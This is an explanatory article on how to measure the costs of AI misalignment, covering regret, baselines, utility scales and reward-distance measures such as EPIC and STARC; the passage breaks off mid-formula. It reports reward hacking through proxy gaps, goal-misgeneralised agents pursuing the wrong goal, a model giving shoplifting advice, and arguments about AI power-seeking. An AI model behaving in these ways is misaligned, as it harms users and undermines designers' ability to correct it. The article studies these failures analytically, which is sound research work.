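# Measuring what AI misalignment costs: realised outcomes, utility loss and harms beyond welfare

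## What counts as a loss from misalignment

AI misalignment is a difference between the objective an AI system pursues and the one people intended for it. For example, a video platform may want viewers to spend their time well but train its recommender to maximise minutes watched. The two objectives overlap because people tend to watch what they enjoy, but clickbait and a fourth hour of viewing in one evening add to minutes watched and are often not time well spent. Researchers use the word both for everyday mismatches like this one and for the hypothetical case of a very capable system that works against human control.

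Whether a mismatch between an AI system's objective and the human one counts as a loss depends on how the system acts on its objective, on the circumstances, and on what people compare the result with. Some writers locate the loss in outcomes, and others in the gap between the two objectives, in how losses fall on particular people, or in wrongs that leave nobody worse off. They all use the same few definitions from decision theory and machine learning.

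### From intended values to outcomes

True utility is a function that scores outcomes by what the affected people value. Nobody can write it down in full, so designers train systems on a proxy objective, usually a reward function that assigns a number to each step or output. Training yields a policy, a rule for what the system does in each situation. The policy and the circumstances together determine the outcomes and therefore their true utility, and errors can arise at each step from choosing the proxy to acting on the policy.

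The objective specified for a model can differ from the one its designers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the "proxy gap", $\Delta = r^* - \tilde r$, where $r^*(x,y)$ is the true objective for input $x$ and output $y$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ is the proxy. How the gap arises depends on where the reward comes from. When human annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict the winner, which reduces many context-dependent judgements to one number. An authoritative tone can then earn reward because answers with that tone tended to win. When an AI judge replaces the annotators, its blind spots pass into the reward. Automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, usually check only the end result, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess score the same. A gap doesn't always matter, however. A proxy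 that is three points too high for every input and output changes no decision. Wang and colleagues therefore speak of misspecification only where the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs.

A correct reward function can still produce a system with the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe the penalties it was accumulating. In a separate test, they flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. This loss of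 skill did little harm, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this environment. The agent that competently followed the bad bot scored well below zero.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the usual names for these two links. Outer alignment means matching the specified objective to the programmers' intended goal, and inner alignment means matching the trained system's learned objective to the specified one. One system can fail on both counts (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025), and observers cannot always tell which link failed. For example, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so that "be informative" fitted the data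 as well as the intended goal did. But the annotators had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so the reward itself may have favoured the answer. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. The answer would affect how to fix the model, but not the size of the shopkeeper's loss.

Making a system more skilled at pursuing its learned objective does not always lead to better outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one model of how the world changes and another of how much reward each state brings. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world makes the system more competent at reaching the wrong goal.

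Some failures involve no consistent goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into squared bias and variance. On a multiple-choice question, a model shows bias if it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance if its answer changes between attempts. They took at least 30 samples per question from reasoning models released in 2025, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Inconsistent errors cause real losses, but a better objective would not necessarily prevent them, so counting everything that AI systems get wrong overstates the losses from misalignment.

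The last two links run from policy to outcome and from outcome to true utility. The outcome recorded for a policy depends a good deal on when it is measured. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent earned reward by chopping trees that regrew more slowly the fewer remained. It got better at chopping, stripped most of its environments of trees, and then earned almost no reward for a long time. Anyone who had measured at the peak would have recorded a success. Evaluators also have to estimate the true utility of an outcome, and a mistake in that estimate changes only the recorded loss.

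### Regret, realised loss and expected loss

The true utility of an outcome $o$ is $U(o)$, and the average true utility that a policy $\pi$ produces is $J(\pi)$. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, an outcome is a whole sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition of $J(\pi)$, which adds up the rewards along each sequence, shrinking later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and averages the totals over the sequences that the policy might produce.

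$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Regret is the shortfall of a policy against the best available one:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)$$

Realised loss concerns what actually happened. It requires a baseline $b$, the outcome against which people count the loss:

$$L(o,b) = U(b) - U(o)$$

Expected loss averages this over everything that could have happened, with each outcome weighted by its probability, just as expected utility does in the textbook account that the philosopher Johanna Thoma sets out:

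$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_o p(o \mid \pi)\,\big[U(b) - U(o)\big] = U(b) - J(\pi)$$

If the baseline has the same value as the best available policy, expected loss equals regret, but realised loss can differ greatly from both. Suppose a system delivers a utility of 20 in 99 runs out of 100 and −180 in the remaining one, while a safer system delivers 20 every time. The risky system averages 18, so its regret is 2. Its realised loss is zero in 99 of the runs and 200 in the other, so someone who watches ten runs will most likely see no loss.

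Realised loss can be negative, which means a gain, but regret cannot, because no policy beats the best one. Researchers use different baselines, often without saying so. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures the welfare loss from training on human feedback against the best attainable average welfare. This aggregate can hide gains for some people and losses for others. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) instead compares a classifier trained with human preferences in its objective with one trained without them, whose predictions are corrected for them afterwards. If the second gives higher expected utility, the difference is the measure of misalignment, and it may be much smaller than the first classifier's shortfall from the best conceivable one.

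### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, offer a toy recommender that makes the role of the baseline easy to see. The designer cares about four attributes of the platform: ad revenue $A$, engagement quality $B$, content diversity $C$ and community well-being $D$. True utility is their sum. Attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four can total at most 100:

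$$U = A + B + C + D, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

Add one assumption, that no attribute can fall below zero. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the floors open, and they prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently low floor allows a loss of any size.)

Because squares grow faster than the numbers themselves, spreading the budget evenly gives the largest sum. The best state is therefore (5, 5, 5, 5), which uses the whole budget and has a utility of 20.

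Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers build a proxy from the first two attributes alone, $A + B$. At the best state the proxy score is 10. The system can raise this score by reducing diversity and well-being and using the freed resources to increase revenue and engagement, and the score keeps rising until diversity and well-being both reach zero. The constraint is then $A^2 + B^2 = 100$, and the proxy is highest when the two attributes are equal, so $A = B = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. At this final state, (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the proxy score has risen to 14.14 and true utility is also 14.14. The regret is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86.

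Whether misalignment leaves people worse off depends on where they began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a platform that starts with a chronological or random feed, high in diversity and well-being. Such a platform might start at (2, 2, 6, 7), which fits within the budget and has a utility of 17. A mediocre platform might start at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a utility of 12.

| Baseline | Utility of the baseline | Realised loss at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) |
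|---|---|---|
| Best attainable state (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 5.86 |
| Start at (2, 2, 6, 7) | 17 | 2.86 |
| Start at (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | −2.14 (a gain) |

The same system, with the same flawed objective and the same final state, harms the users of one platform and benefits those of the other. The loss from misalignment could therefore be positive or negative, depending on the baseline, so any claim about it needs to state which baseline it uses. A designer deciding what to put into the objective should compare the final state with the best state, while a regulator deciding whether the platform should have switched the system on should compare it with the starting state.

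The "best attainable" outcome also depends on which options we count as available. A proxy that counts $k$ of the four attributes equally ends with a true utility of $10\sqrt{k}$, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.14 for two and 17.32 for three. Measuring a third attribute would cut the regret from 5.86 to 2.68. But if the designers could measure only two attributes and had to let the system run to the end, every pair would have given 14.14, so their regret against the available options would be zero.

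They might also have stopped early. Suppose the system on the first platform raises revenue and engagement together while diversity and well-being shrink in proportion. True utility then rises from 17 to about 19.97, close to the maximum, before falling to 14.14, so a user survey halfway through would have shown a real improvement.

### Units and zeros

If a recommender has a regret of 5.86 and a warehouse robot has a regret of 40, those numbers alone don't show which case is worse. A utility function represents preferences, including preferences between gambles, and it still represents the same preferences if we multiply it by any positive number or add any constant. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different degree sizes and zero points, and no physical fact makes 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C.

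Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but turns a regret of 1 into a regret of 10. Dividing regret by the best attainable value removes this dependence on scale, but the result still depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set. For the recommender, the loss is 5.86 / 20, or 29%. Adding 80 to every utility changes nobody's preferences, yet the same loss becomes 5.86 / 100, or about 6%.

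Turner's remedy is proportional regret, which divides by the whole range between the best and the worst policy. In simplified notation:

$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

The worst state of the toy platform is (0, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 0, so the proportional regret is 5.86 / 20 = 0.293. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 80 gives the best state a score of 280, the proxy's end state 221.4 and the worst state 80, but the proportional regret is still 58.6 / 200 = 0.293. Karwowski and colleagues make an equivalent correction by rescaling each reward function so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

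Turner also uses the measure to ask what designers can guarantee when they do not know the true objective. If they cannot rule out either a reward function or its exact opposite, no fixed policy guarantees a proportional regret below one half, because a policy that loses a share $p$ under one loses $1 - p$ under the other. Correcting the system later can reduce the worst-case regret. If people install the right policy after $t$ steps, and the system can always return to its starting state within $k$ steps, that regret is at most $1 - \gamma^{t+k}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $t + k = 20$, the bound is about 18%. The result assumes that people can replace the policy with any other, which Turner calls unrealistic.

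Proportional regret depends on the range of attainable utilities, so it can change even when the users' position does not. If the toy platform's utility could also fall to −980, the same loss of 5.86 would shrink to 0.6% of the attainable range. Proportional regret also does not account for the stakes. For example, losing 29% of what a playlist generator could achieve matters less than losing 29% of what a hospital triage system could.

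To compare stakes, analysts convert utility into a measure with a unit, usually money. If each user would pay two dollars a month for one more point of utility, the regret of 5.86 comes to $11.72 per user per month, which can be compared with losses from a bank's lending model. This conversion assumes that every point is worth the same amount, and it makes a loss look smaller when the person who bears it can pay little. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year, which counts a year in perfect health as one and death as zero. This measure has both a unit and a zero, but it assumes a fixed rate of exchange between living longer and living better.

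Macroeconomic models tend to use consumption. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) human welfare is

$$W = \log c_1 + \beta\,[\log Y + q(X)\log\rho]$$

where $c_1$ is consumption now, $Y$ is later output, $\beta$ is the weight on the future, and the last term carries the expected loss from misalignment. The logarithm turns welfare into percentages: a fall of 0.1 in $W$ equals a cut of about 9.5% in present consumption. A 1% chance of keeping only half of later output contributes $0.01 \times \log 0.5 \approx -0.007$, about the same as a certain cut of 0.7% in that output. The logarithm also builds in two judgements, that halving consumption hurts a rich person exactly as much as a poor one, and that losing everything is infinitely bad. For risks near the catastrophic end, the second can dominate the answer.

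Money equivalents also rely on the assumption that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject this because people's preferences are not always self-interested and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. There is more dispute about informed preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* holds that satisfying them can constitute welfare, while Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, denies this. A viewer who chooses a fourth hour of video every night gets what she prefers each time but may still be worse off.

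## The view that only the resulting outcomes matter

The formulas for regret and realised loss contain policies, outcomes and the true utility of those outcomes. They have no term for the system's objective, and people who hold the outcome view think this is correct because an objective affects people only through the choices it produces. If two systems would make the same choice in every situation they meet, everyone fares the same under either, even if their objectives differ. A mismatched objective therefore causes a loss only if it changes a choice, and the size of the loss is how much worse the resulting outcome is for people.

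Defenders of this view can count expected loss as well as realised loss, so they need not wait for accidents before acting. They only deny that a flawed objective is bad apart from its likely effects.

### Goals, behaviour and outcomes

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Suppose it orders drinks for an office and overrates every cup of green tea by 0.01, on a scale where a good cup of coffee is worth 1. If someone prefers coffee by 0.3, the system still orders coffee. The bias can change an order only when green tea is worse than the best drink by less than 0.01, so most orders stay the same. When an order does change, the drinker loses less than 0.01.

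Whether this system counts as misaligned depends on the definition. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whom Thorstad quotes, call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, and the tea system's goals are misaligned by that test. Joe Carlsmith instead defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. The tea system shows none until the extra 0.01 affects an order. But in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith counts a system as fully aligned only if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input that the basic physical conditions of our universe allow. The tea system falls short of this standard even if nobody ever places an order close enough for the bias to change the outcome. On the outcome view, such an order matters only in proportion to the chance that someone places it.

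Bad outcomes can also occur without misalignment. Carlsmith imagines Bob, who wants only to maximise paperclips and builds Fred, a machine with the same aim. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as it keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if some of its attempts reduce the number of paperclips or kill Bob. In those cases, Bob's loss comes from Fred's incompetence. On the outcome view, isolating the effect of misalignment therefore requires comparing what happened with what an equally skilled system with the intended objective would have brought about.

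Thorstad wants to block the inference from "AI systems will be misaligned" to "AI systems will try to disempower humanity". The tea system fits the first claim but doesn't support the second. An argument for the second needs a far worse kind of misalignment, such as a system that treats people losing control as much less bad than it really is. He adds that a badly worded goal need not lead to bad behaviour. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer about a hypothetical case may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real one.

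A flawed goal can also be harmless until circumstances change, as with the agent that learned to follow its companion around the coloured spheres. Past good outcomes are therefore evidence only about similar situations, which is one reason some researchers prefer to measure the distance between objectives directly.

Three recent results show that how closely an AI's objectives match human ones does not reliably predict how good the outcomes are, so it matters whether researchers measure the match or the outcomes.

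### A misaligned assistant that improves a person's choice

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) begins with a driver, Alice, who has three routes to choose from. Her true ranking is $x_1, x_2, x_3$, and only $x_1$ has any value to her. On her own, she mistakes $x_2$ for the best route 10% of the time and picks $x_1$ the other 90%. If a navigation app shows her only $x_1$ and $x_3$, which she never confuses, she picks the best route every time. An app that shared her ranking would show her $x_1$ and $x_2$, and she would still pick the best route only 90% of the time.

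In the general model, an assistant ranks a set of items and shows the person its top few. From those, she picks the one she ranks highest. Both rankings can contain random errors. Song and colleagues call the assistant and the person misaligned if their true rankings, before any errors, differ.

Suppose an assistant wrongly ranks a worse item above a better one, so that the worse item replaces the better one on some of a user's shortlists. Because the worse item attracts her less, she becomes less likely to pick the demoted item and more likely to pick each of the others. She is worse off if the demoted item was her favourite, but better off if the swapped items were the two she values least, because she is then more likely to pick her favourite.

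Song and colleagues prove that, for a person who values only her favourite item, the best assistant ranks that item first and everything else in the reverse of her order. The worst assistant ranks everything else in her order but puts her favourite last. With ten items, the best assistant disagrees with her on 36 of the 45 pairs and the worst on only nine, so anyone who chose the assistant with fewer disagreements would pick the wrong one.

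A sceptic could reply that she is indifferent among the other nine items, so reversing them is hardly a disagreement about anything she cares about. That is fair, but the effect doesn't depend on indifference. In another of their examples, four items are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 to the person, and one assistant swaps the second and third. Her errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, in which the probability of a ranking $\pi$ falls with the number of pairs $d$ that it orders differently from the true ranking $\pi^*$:

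$$P(\pi) \propto e^{-\phi\, d(\pi^*,\,\pi)}$$

The person chooses more accurately when $\phi$ is higher. At $\phi = 1$, she picks the best item about 73% of the time from a shortlist of the first and second items, which gives her an average value of about 74. From a shortlist of the first and third items, she picks the best about 84% of the time, for an average value of about 85. She does better with the assistant that shows her the second shortlist more often, even though that assistant wrongly ranks an item worth 1 above an item worth 2.

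The conditions are fairly restrictive. Misalignment of this kind helps when one item is far more valuable than the two the assistant swaps, those two are clearly apart in the person's ranking, and she is reasonably accurate. It does harm if both swapped items are near the top of her ranking. It also does harm if she makes many errors, unless the swapped items are the ones she values least. In the researchers' simulations with four items, the aligned assistant did best when the values differed moderately. Misaligned assistants that still ranked her favourite first did better only when the favourite was worth much more than the rest.

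Nobody knows how often real choices meet these conditions. Song and colleagues used sushi rankings from about 5,000 people but had to simulate the errors, because they knew of no dataset that separates mistakes from differences in taste. As the simulated diners became more accurate, a fixed menu of three items eventually helped a smaller share of them. The model also assumes that the order of a shortlist doesn't influence people, which Song and colleagues say is almost certainly false.

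The larger objection is that Alice makes the final choice. An app that ranks $x_3$ first, $x_1$ second and $x_2$ last would show her the same two routes as before, and she would still pick $x_1$ every time. A self-driving car with that ranking would take $x_3$ every time, and she would get nothing. The two kinds of misalignment look equally harmless because Alice chooses the route, so the result gives no reason to expect them to be equally harmless in a system that acts without her.

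### Training on the right objective can give worse results

Software that reads chest X-rays can miss a case of pneumonia or raise a false alarm. Suppose a hospital regards a miss as 99 times as costly. The obvious approach is to put that ratio into the training objective, so that the system learns from exactly the trade-off that the hospital cares about. The experiments in *Misaligned by Design* compare this approach with ordinary training, which gives every diagnosis the same weight, followed by an adjustment of the finished model's predictions. If ordinary training gives a probability $q$ of pneumonia, the adjusted score is

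$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

A probability of 1% becomes a score of 50%. With only two possible diagnoses, the hospital should therefore flag every patient whose probability of pneumonia exceeds 1%.

The adjusted model did better than the one trained on the hospital's ratio, even by the hospital's own 99-to-1 measure. According to the paper, this is because a classifier has to learn to extract information from images as well as choose what to report based on that information. It learns to extract more information through many small changes to the model during training, each of which should lower the training loss.

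Weighting that loss by the ratio gives the model the right incentive when it chooses, but weakens its incentive to learn. If the model can tell only that an X-ray has a 10% probability of showing pneumonia, its best report under the 99-to-1 ratio is already about 92%. If it learns to spot a faint shadow that raises the probability to 50%, its best report rises only to 99%, whereas under ordinary training the report would move from 10% to 50%. Over most of the range, reading the image better barely changes the weighted report, so training does little to encourage it. If the loss counted only pneumonia cases, the model could report pneumonia for every patient and would have nothing to learn. At extreme probabilities, however, the weighted loss gives a stronger incentive to learn, so weighting might help on tasks where the early learning is very easy.

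The researchers trained a neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, giving extra weight to a different condition each time. They also fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures, giving extra weight to the class that was hardest to recognise. The table shows averages over five training runs. Lower weighted loss and higher decision utility are better. Decision utility depends only on the final classifications.

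| Class with 99-to-1 weight | Weighted loss, ratio in training | Weighted loss, ratio applied afterwards | Decision utility, ratio in training | Decision utility, ratio applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
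| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the ratio after training, instead of weighting the training, cut the weighted loss by 7% for pneumonia, 15% for maple trees and 27% for cats. For every class except infiltration, the worst run adjusted after training beat the best run with weighted training. The final decisions improved much less. Decision utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia and did not change for two of the other conditions. The pneumonia figure is noisy because only about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so a few cases can change it.

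The hospital's objective is still needed. When the researchers used ordinary training and left out the adjustment, the model did worse on the weighted measure than the one trained with the ratio. The ratio has to be applied at some stage, and in these tasks it helped more at the end than during training.

Someone who thinks the gap between objectives matters can reasonably reply that both finished systems aim at the hospital's 99-to-1 trade-off, and that one has simply learned to read X-rays better. The difference would then be one of skill, like Fred's failures with paperclips. The experiments are evidence against judging a system by how closely its training objective matches the intended one, but not against comparing what the finished systems aim at. Later adjustment also depends on people being able to state the ratio and on the system reporting probabilities they can apply it to, so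 it helps much less with an objective that nobody can write down.

### Several misaligned assistants can serve one user

The first two results each involve a single system. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a person could do well with several systems when none of them shares her objective. One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI assistants that drug companies own or sponsor. Suppose three companies make all the available drugs, and each assistant scores a treatment by its benefit to the patient, plus a bonus of 0.3 if its own company makes the drug. Every assistant is biased, but the average of the three scores is always the patient's benefit plus 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

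The general condition is that some weighted average of the assistants' utilities comes close to the user's. If $U_i(a,y)$ is the utility of assistant $i$ when the user takes action $a$ and the state of the world is $y$, and $u(a,y)$ is the user's own utility, there must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\, U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y$$

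With all three drug companies in the market, $\varepsilon$ is zero. If one company stays out, the average of the other two adds 0.15 to the score of their own drugs and nothing to the score of the absent company's drugs. The best constant then leaves an error of $\varepsilon = 0.075$.

In the version of the model with the fewest assumptions, each provider commits to how its assistant will converse. The user evaluates the assistants, picks the one that serves her best, and acts on what she learns. The providers care about what she does even if she picks a rival's assistant. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own assistant, the user's utility is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what a perfectly aligned assistant would have given her. In the drug example with one company missing, she would lose at most 0.15.

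The proof is by contradiction. If the user got less than this, any provider could win her over by offering the assistant that a perfectly aligned provider would have offered, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider did so. Since the market is in equilibrium, no provider would gain from that outcome, so the weighted average of their utilities would be no higher. That average follows the user's own utility to within $\varepsilon$ both before and after the change, so the change could improve her position by at most $2\varepsilon$, which contradicts the starting assumption. Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who talks to all the assistants at once, under a further condition that holds, for example, if a perfectly aligned assistant could have led her to her best action.

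To test whether suitable weights exist, they wrote 100 variations of a prompt and used each one to make a language model rate movies. The best non-negative weighting of the 100 sets of ratings matched average human ratings with about 75% less error than the best single set. On 1,000 ethical scenarios the reduction was about 52%, though the comparison there was with a language model prompted to answer like an ordinary person, not with real people. Weighted combinations of nine models' opinions also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any single model did. The weights mattered, since an unweighted average of the movie ratings did worse than the best single set.

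Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six assistants. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, and it usually rose noticeably when a second assistant joined the first.

These tests support the condition only loosely. The theorem needs a limit on the error in every case that could arise in equilibrium or under the aligned assistant, but the tests measure average squared error, which can be low even when a few cases are badly wrong. The theorem also assumes that providers reach an equilibrium and that the user draws the correct conclusions from what she hears. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised.

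The condition may also be hard to meet in practice. Collina and colleagues show that if the assistants' errors are independent and zero on average, a large enough group of assistants will satisfy it with equal weights. With ten actions, ten states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their formula gives 415 assistants for 95% confidence. Better weights might reduce that number, but real errors are unlikely to be independent. If every provider earns more when users stay online longer, the resulting bias remains in every weighted average.

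As with Alice's routes, the user takes the final action herself, so the assistants affect the world only through what they tell her. She can also turn to a competitor if one of them serves her badly. If a hospital instead lets one company's assistant prescribe on its own, the assistant's bonus of 0.3 means that the patient gets the company's drug whenever it is less than 0.3 worse for the patient than the best alternative. The hospital could try several such systems before choosing one, but the trial would reveal the bias only in the kinds of cases that came up while it ran.

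## The view that the gap between objectives should be measured directly

Some researchers want to measure misalignment as a distance between two objectives, which they can compute without waiting for outcomes. For example, a hospital that could compare a prescribing system's objective with its own would find the bonus of 0.3 for the maker's drugs before treating anyone.

The usual alternative is to train a system on a learned reward function and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), and point out that it can mislead in both directions. If the training algorithm does a poor job, a good objective looks bad, because the test cannot separate the system's aims from its skill. A bad objective can also look good. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, while the system has learned to prefer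 A to C and C to B. In every test where A is available, the system correctly goes to A. If A is out of reach after deployment, it goes to C, the worst of the three for the person.

An easier check is to compare the learned reward with human judgements on a set of test cases. This only covers cases like those in the set, and *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system optimising the reward will move into situations unlike them.

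People who hold the outcome view can accept all of this, but they would still want to know whether a distance between objectives predicts losses well enough to be worth reporting.

### Differences that change no decision

The obvious measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two reward functions, but it fails badly. If the true rewards for three actions are (1, 0.8, 0) and a proxy gives them (100, 80, 0), the distance is about 127, yet the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true rewards do. If the true rewards are instead (0.01, 0.008, 0) and the proxy gives them the opposite signs, the distance is only 0.026, but the proxy ranks the worst action highest. Skalse and colleagues show that this can happen with any reward function that isn't constant, and that the distance can be arbitrarily large in the harmless case or arbitrarily small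 in the harmful one.

Scale is one difference that cannot affect behaviour. In tasks with several steps there are two more. One is potential shaping, which designers often use to speed up learning. They might reward a robot for each step towards its charger and penalise it for each step away. If $\Phi(s)$ is a score for how promising state $s$ is, the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, nearly all of these terms cancel:

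$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every route earns the same total bonus, which depends only on where the robot started, so no policy gains on any other.

The other difference arises when an action has a random result. Suppose pressing a button sends the robot to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the first room and 0 for the second has the same average as a reward of 5 for either, so the robot has the same reason to press the button. Skalse and colleagues call this change redistribution. It leaves behaviour unchanged only while the probabilities stay the same, so whether two reward functions are equivalent can depend on the environment.

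In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. A good distance should therefore be zero when two reward functions differ only by these changes, and positive otherwise.

### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore scaling and shaping. It begins by rewriting each reward function in a standard form:

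$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. The formula takes the reward for a step, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the state where the step ends, and subtracts both the average reward for leaving the state where it began and a constant. If a designer raises $\Phi(s)$ by 1, the reward for a step out of $s$ falls by 1, but so does the average that the formula subtracts, so the shaping cancels.

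EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two rewritten functions over a chosen spread of possible steps. Correlation ignores scale. The last step turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This is 0 for equivalent objectives, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The calculation includes steps that are impossible in the training environment, because they may become possible somewhere else. This makes EPIC attractive to anyone worried about deployment, and Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret that holds even for environments the system has never met. Suppose a system follows the best policy for $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$. With finitely many states and actions, its regret is at most

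$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward function and $K$ measures how badly the chosen spread of steps under-represents what the two best policies actually do. The bound can be very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, an even spread over all steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, $K$ can be as high as 400. The number multiplying $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ and the distance is then 128,000, so at a distance of just 0.01 the bound already exceeds any loss that the environment could produce. A better-chosen spread would tighten it, but choosing the best one requires knowing the two best policies, and finding those takes the training that EPIC was meant to avoid.

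Wulfe and colleagues tried to make the measurement more relevant in 2022 with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses what the researcher knows about how the environment works. Where EPIC draws states independently, DARD draws states that can actually follow:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The remaining steps are the same as in EPIC.

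Wulfe and colleagues gave no bound on regret for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues found problems with how it is constructed. The last term of the formula contains a step from $S'$ to $S''$, which may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states that follow each other in a fixed cycle, whatever the system does. Two reward functions can agree on every step of the cycle and differ only on steps that never happen. DARD puts them some distance apart, even though they always give the system the same reward. It is also unclear whether the rewritten function always ranks policies as the original did.

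### STARC and its bounds

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes redistribution. Gleave, who co-wrote the STARC paper criticising EPIC, also helped invent EPIC.

A STARC distance takes three steps, and the researcher has some choice at each. One way to carry out the first is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the average total reward from following it from state $s$ onwards. The rewritten reward is

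$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is whatever state the environment produces after action $a$. The result is how much better it is to take $a$ once and then return to $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ all along. Any two functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution give the same result. The second step divides by the size of the rewritten function, which removes scale, and the third measures how far apart the two results are.

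Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1. In place of each reward function they take the smallest of its equivalents, $c(R)$, and then compute

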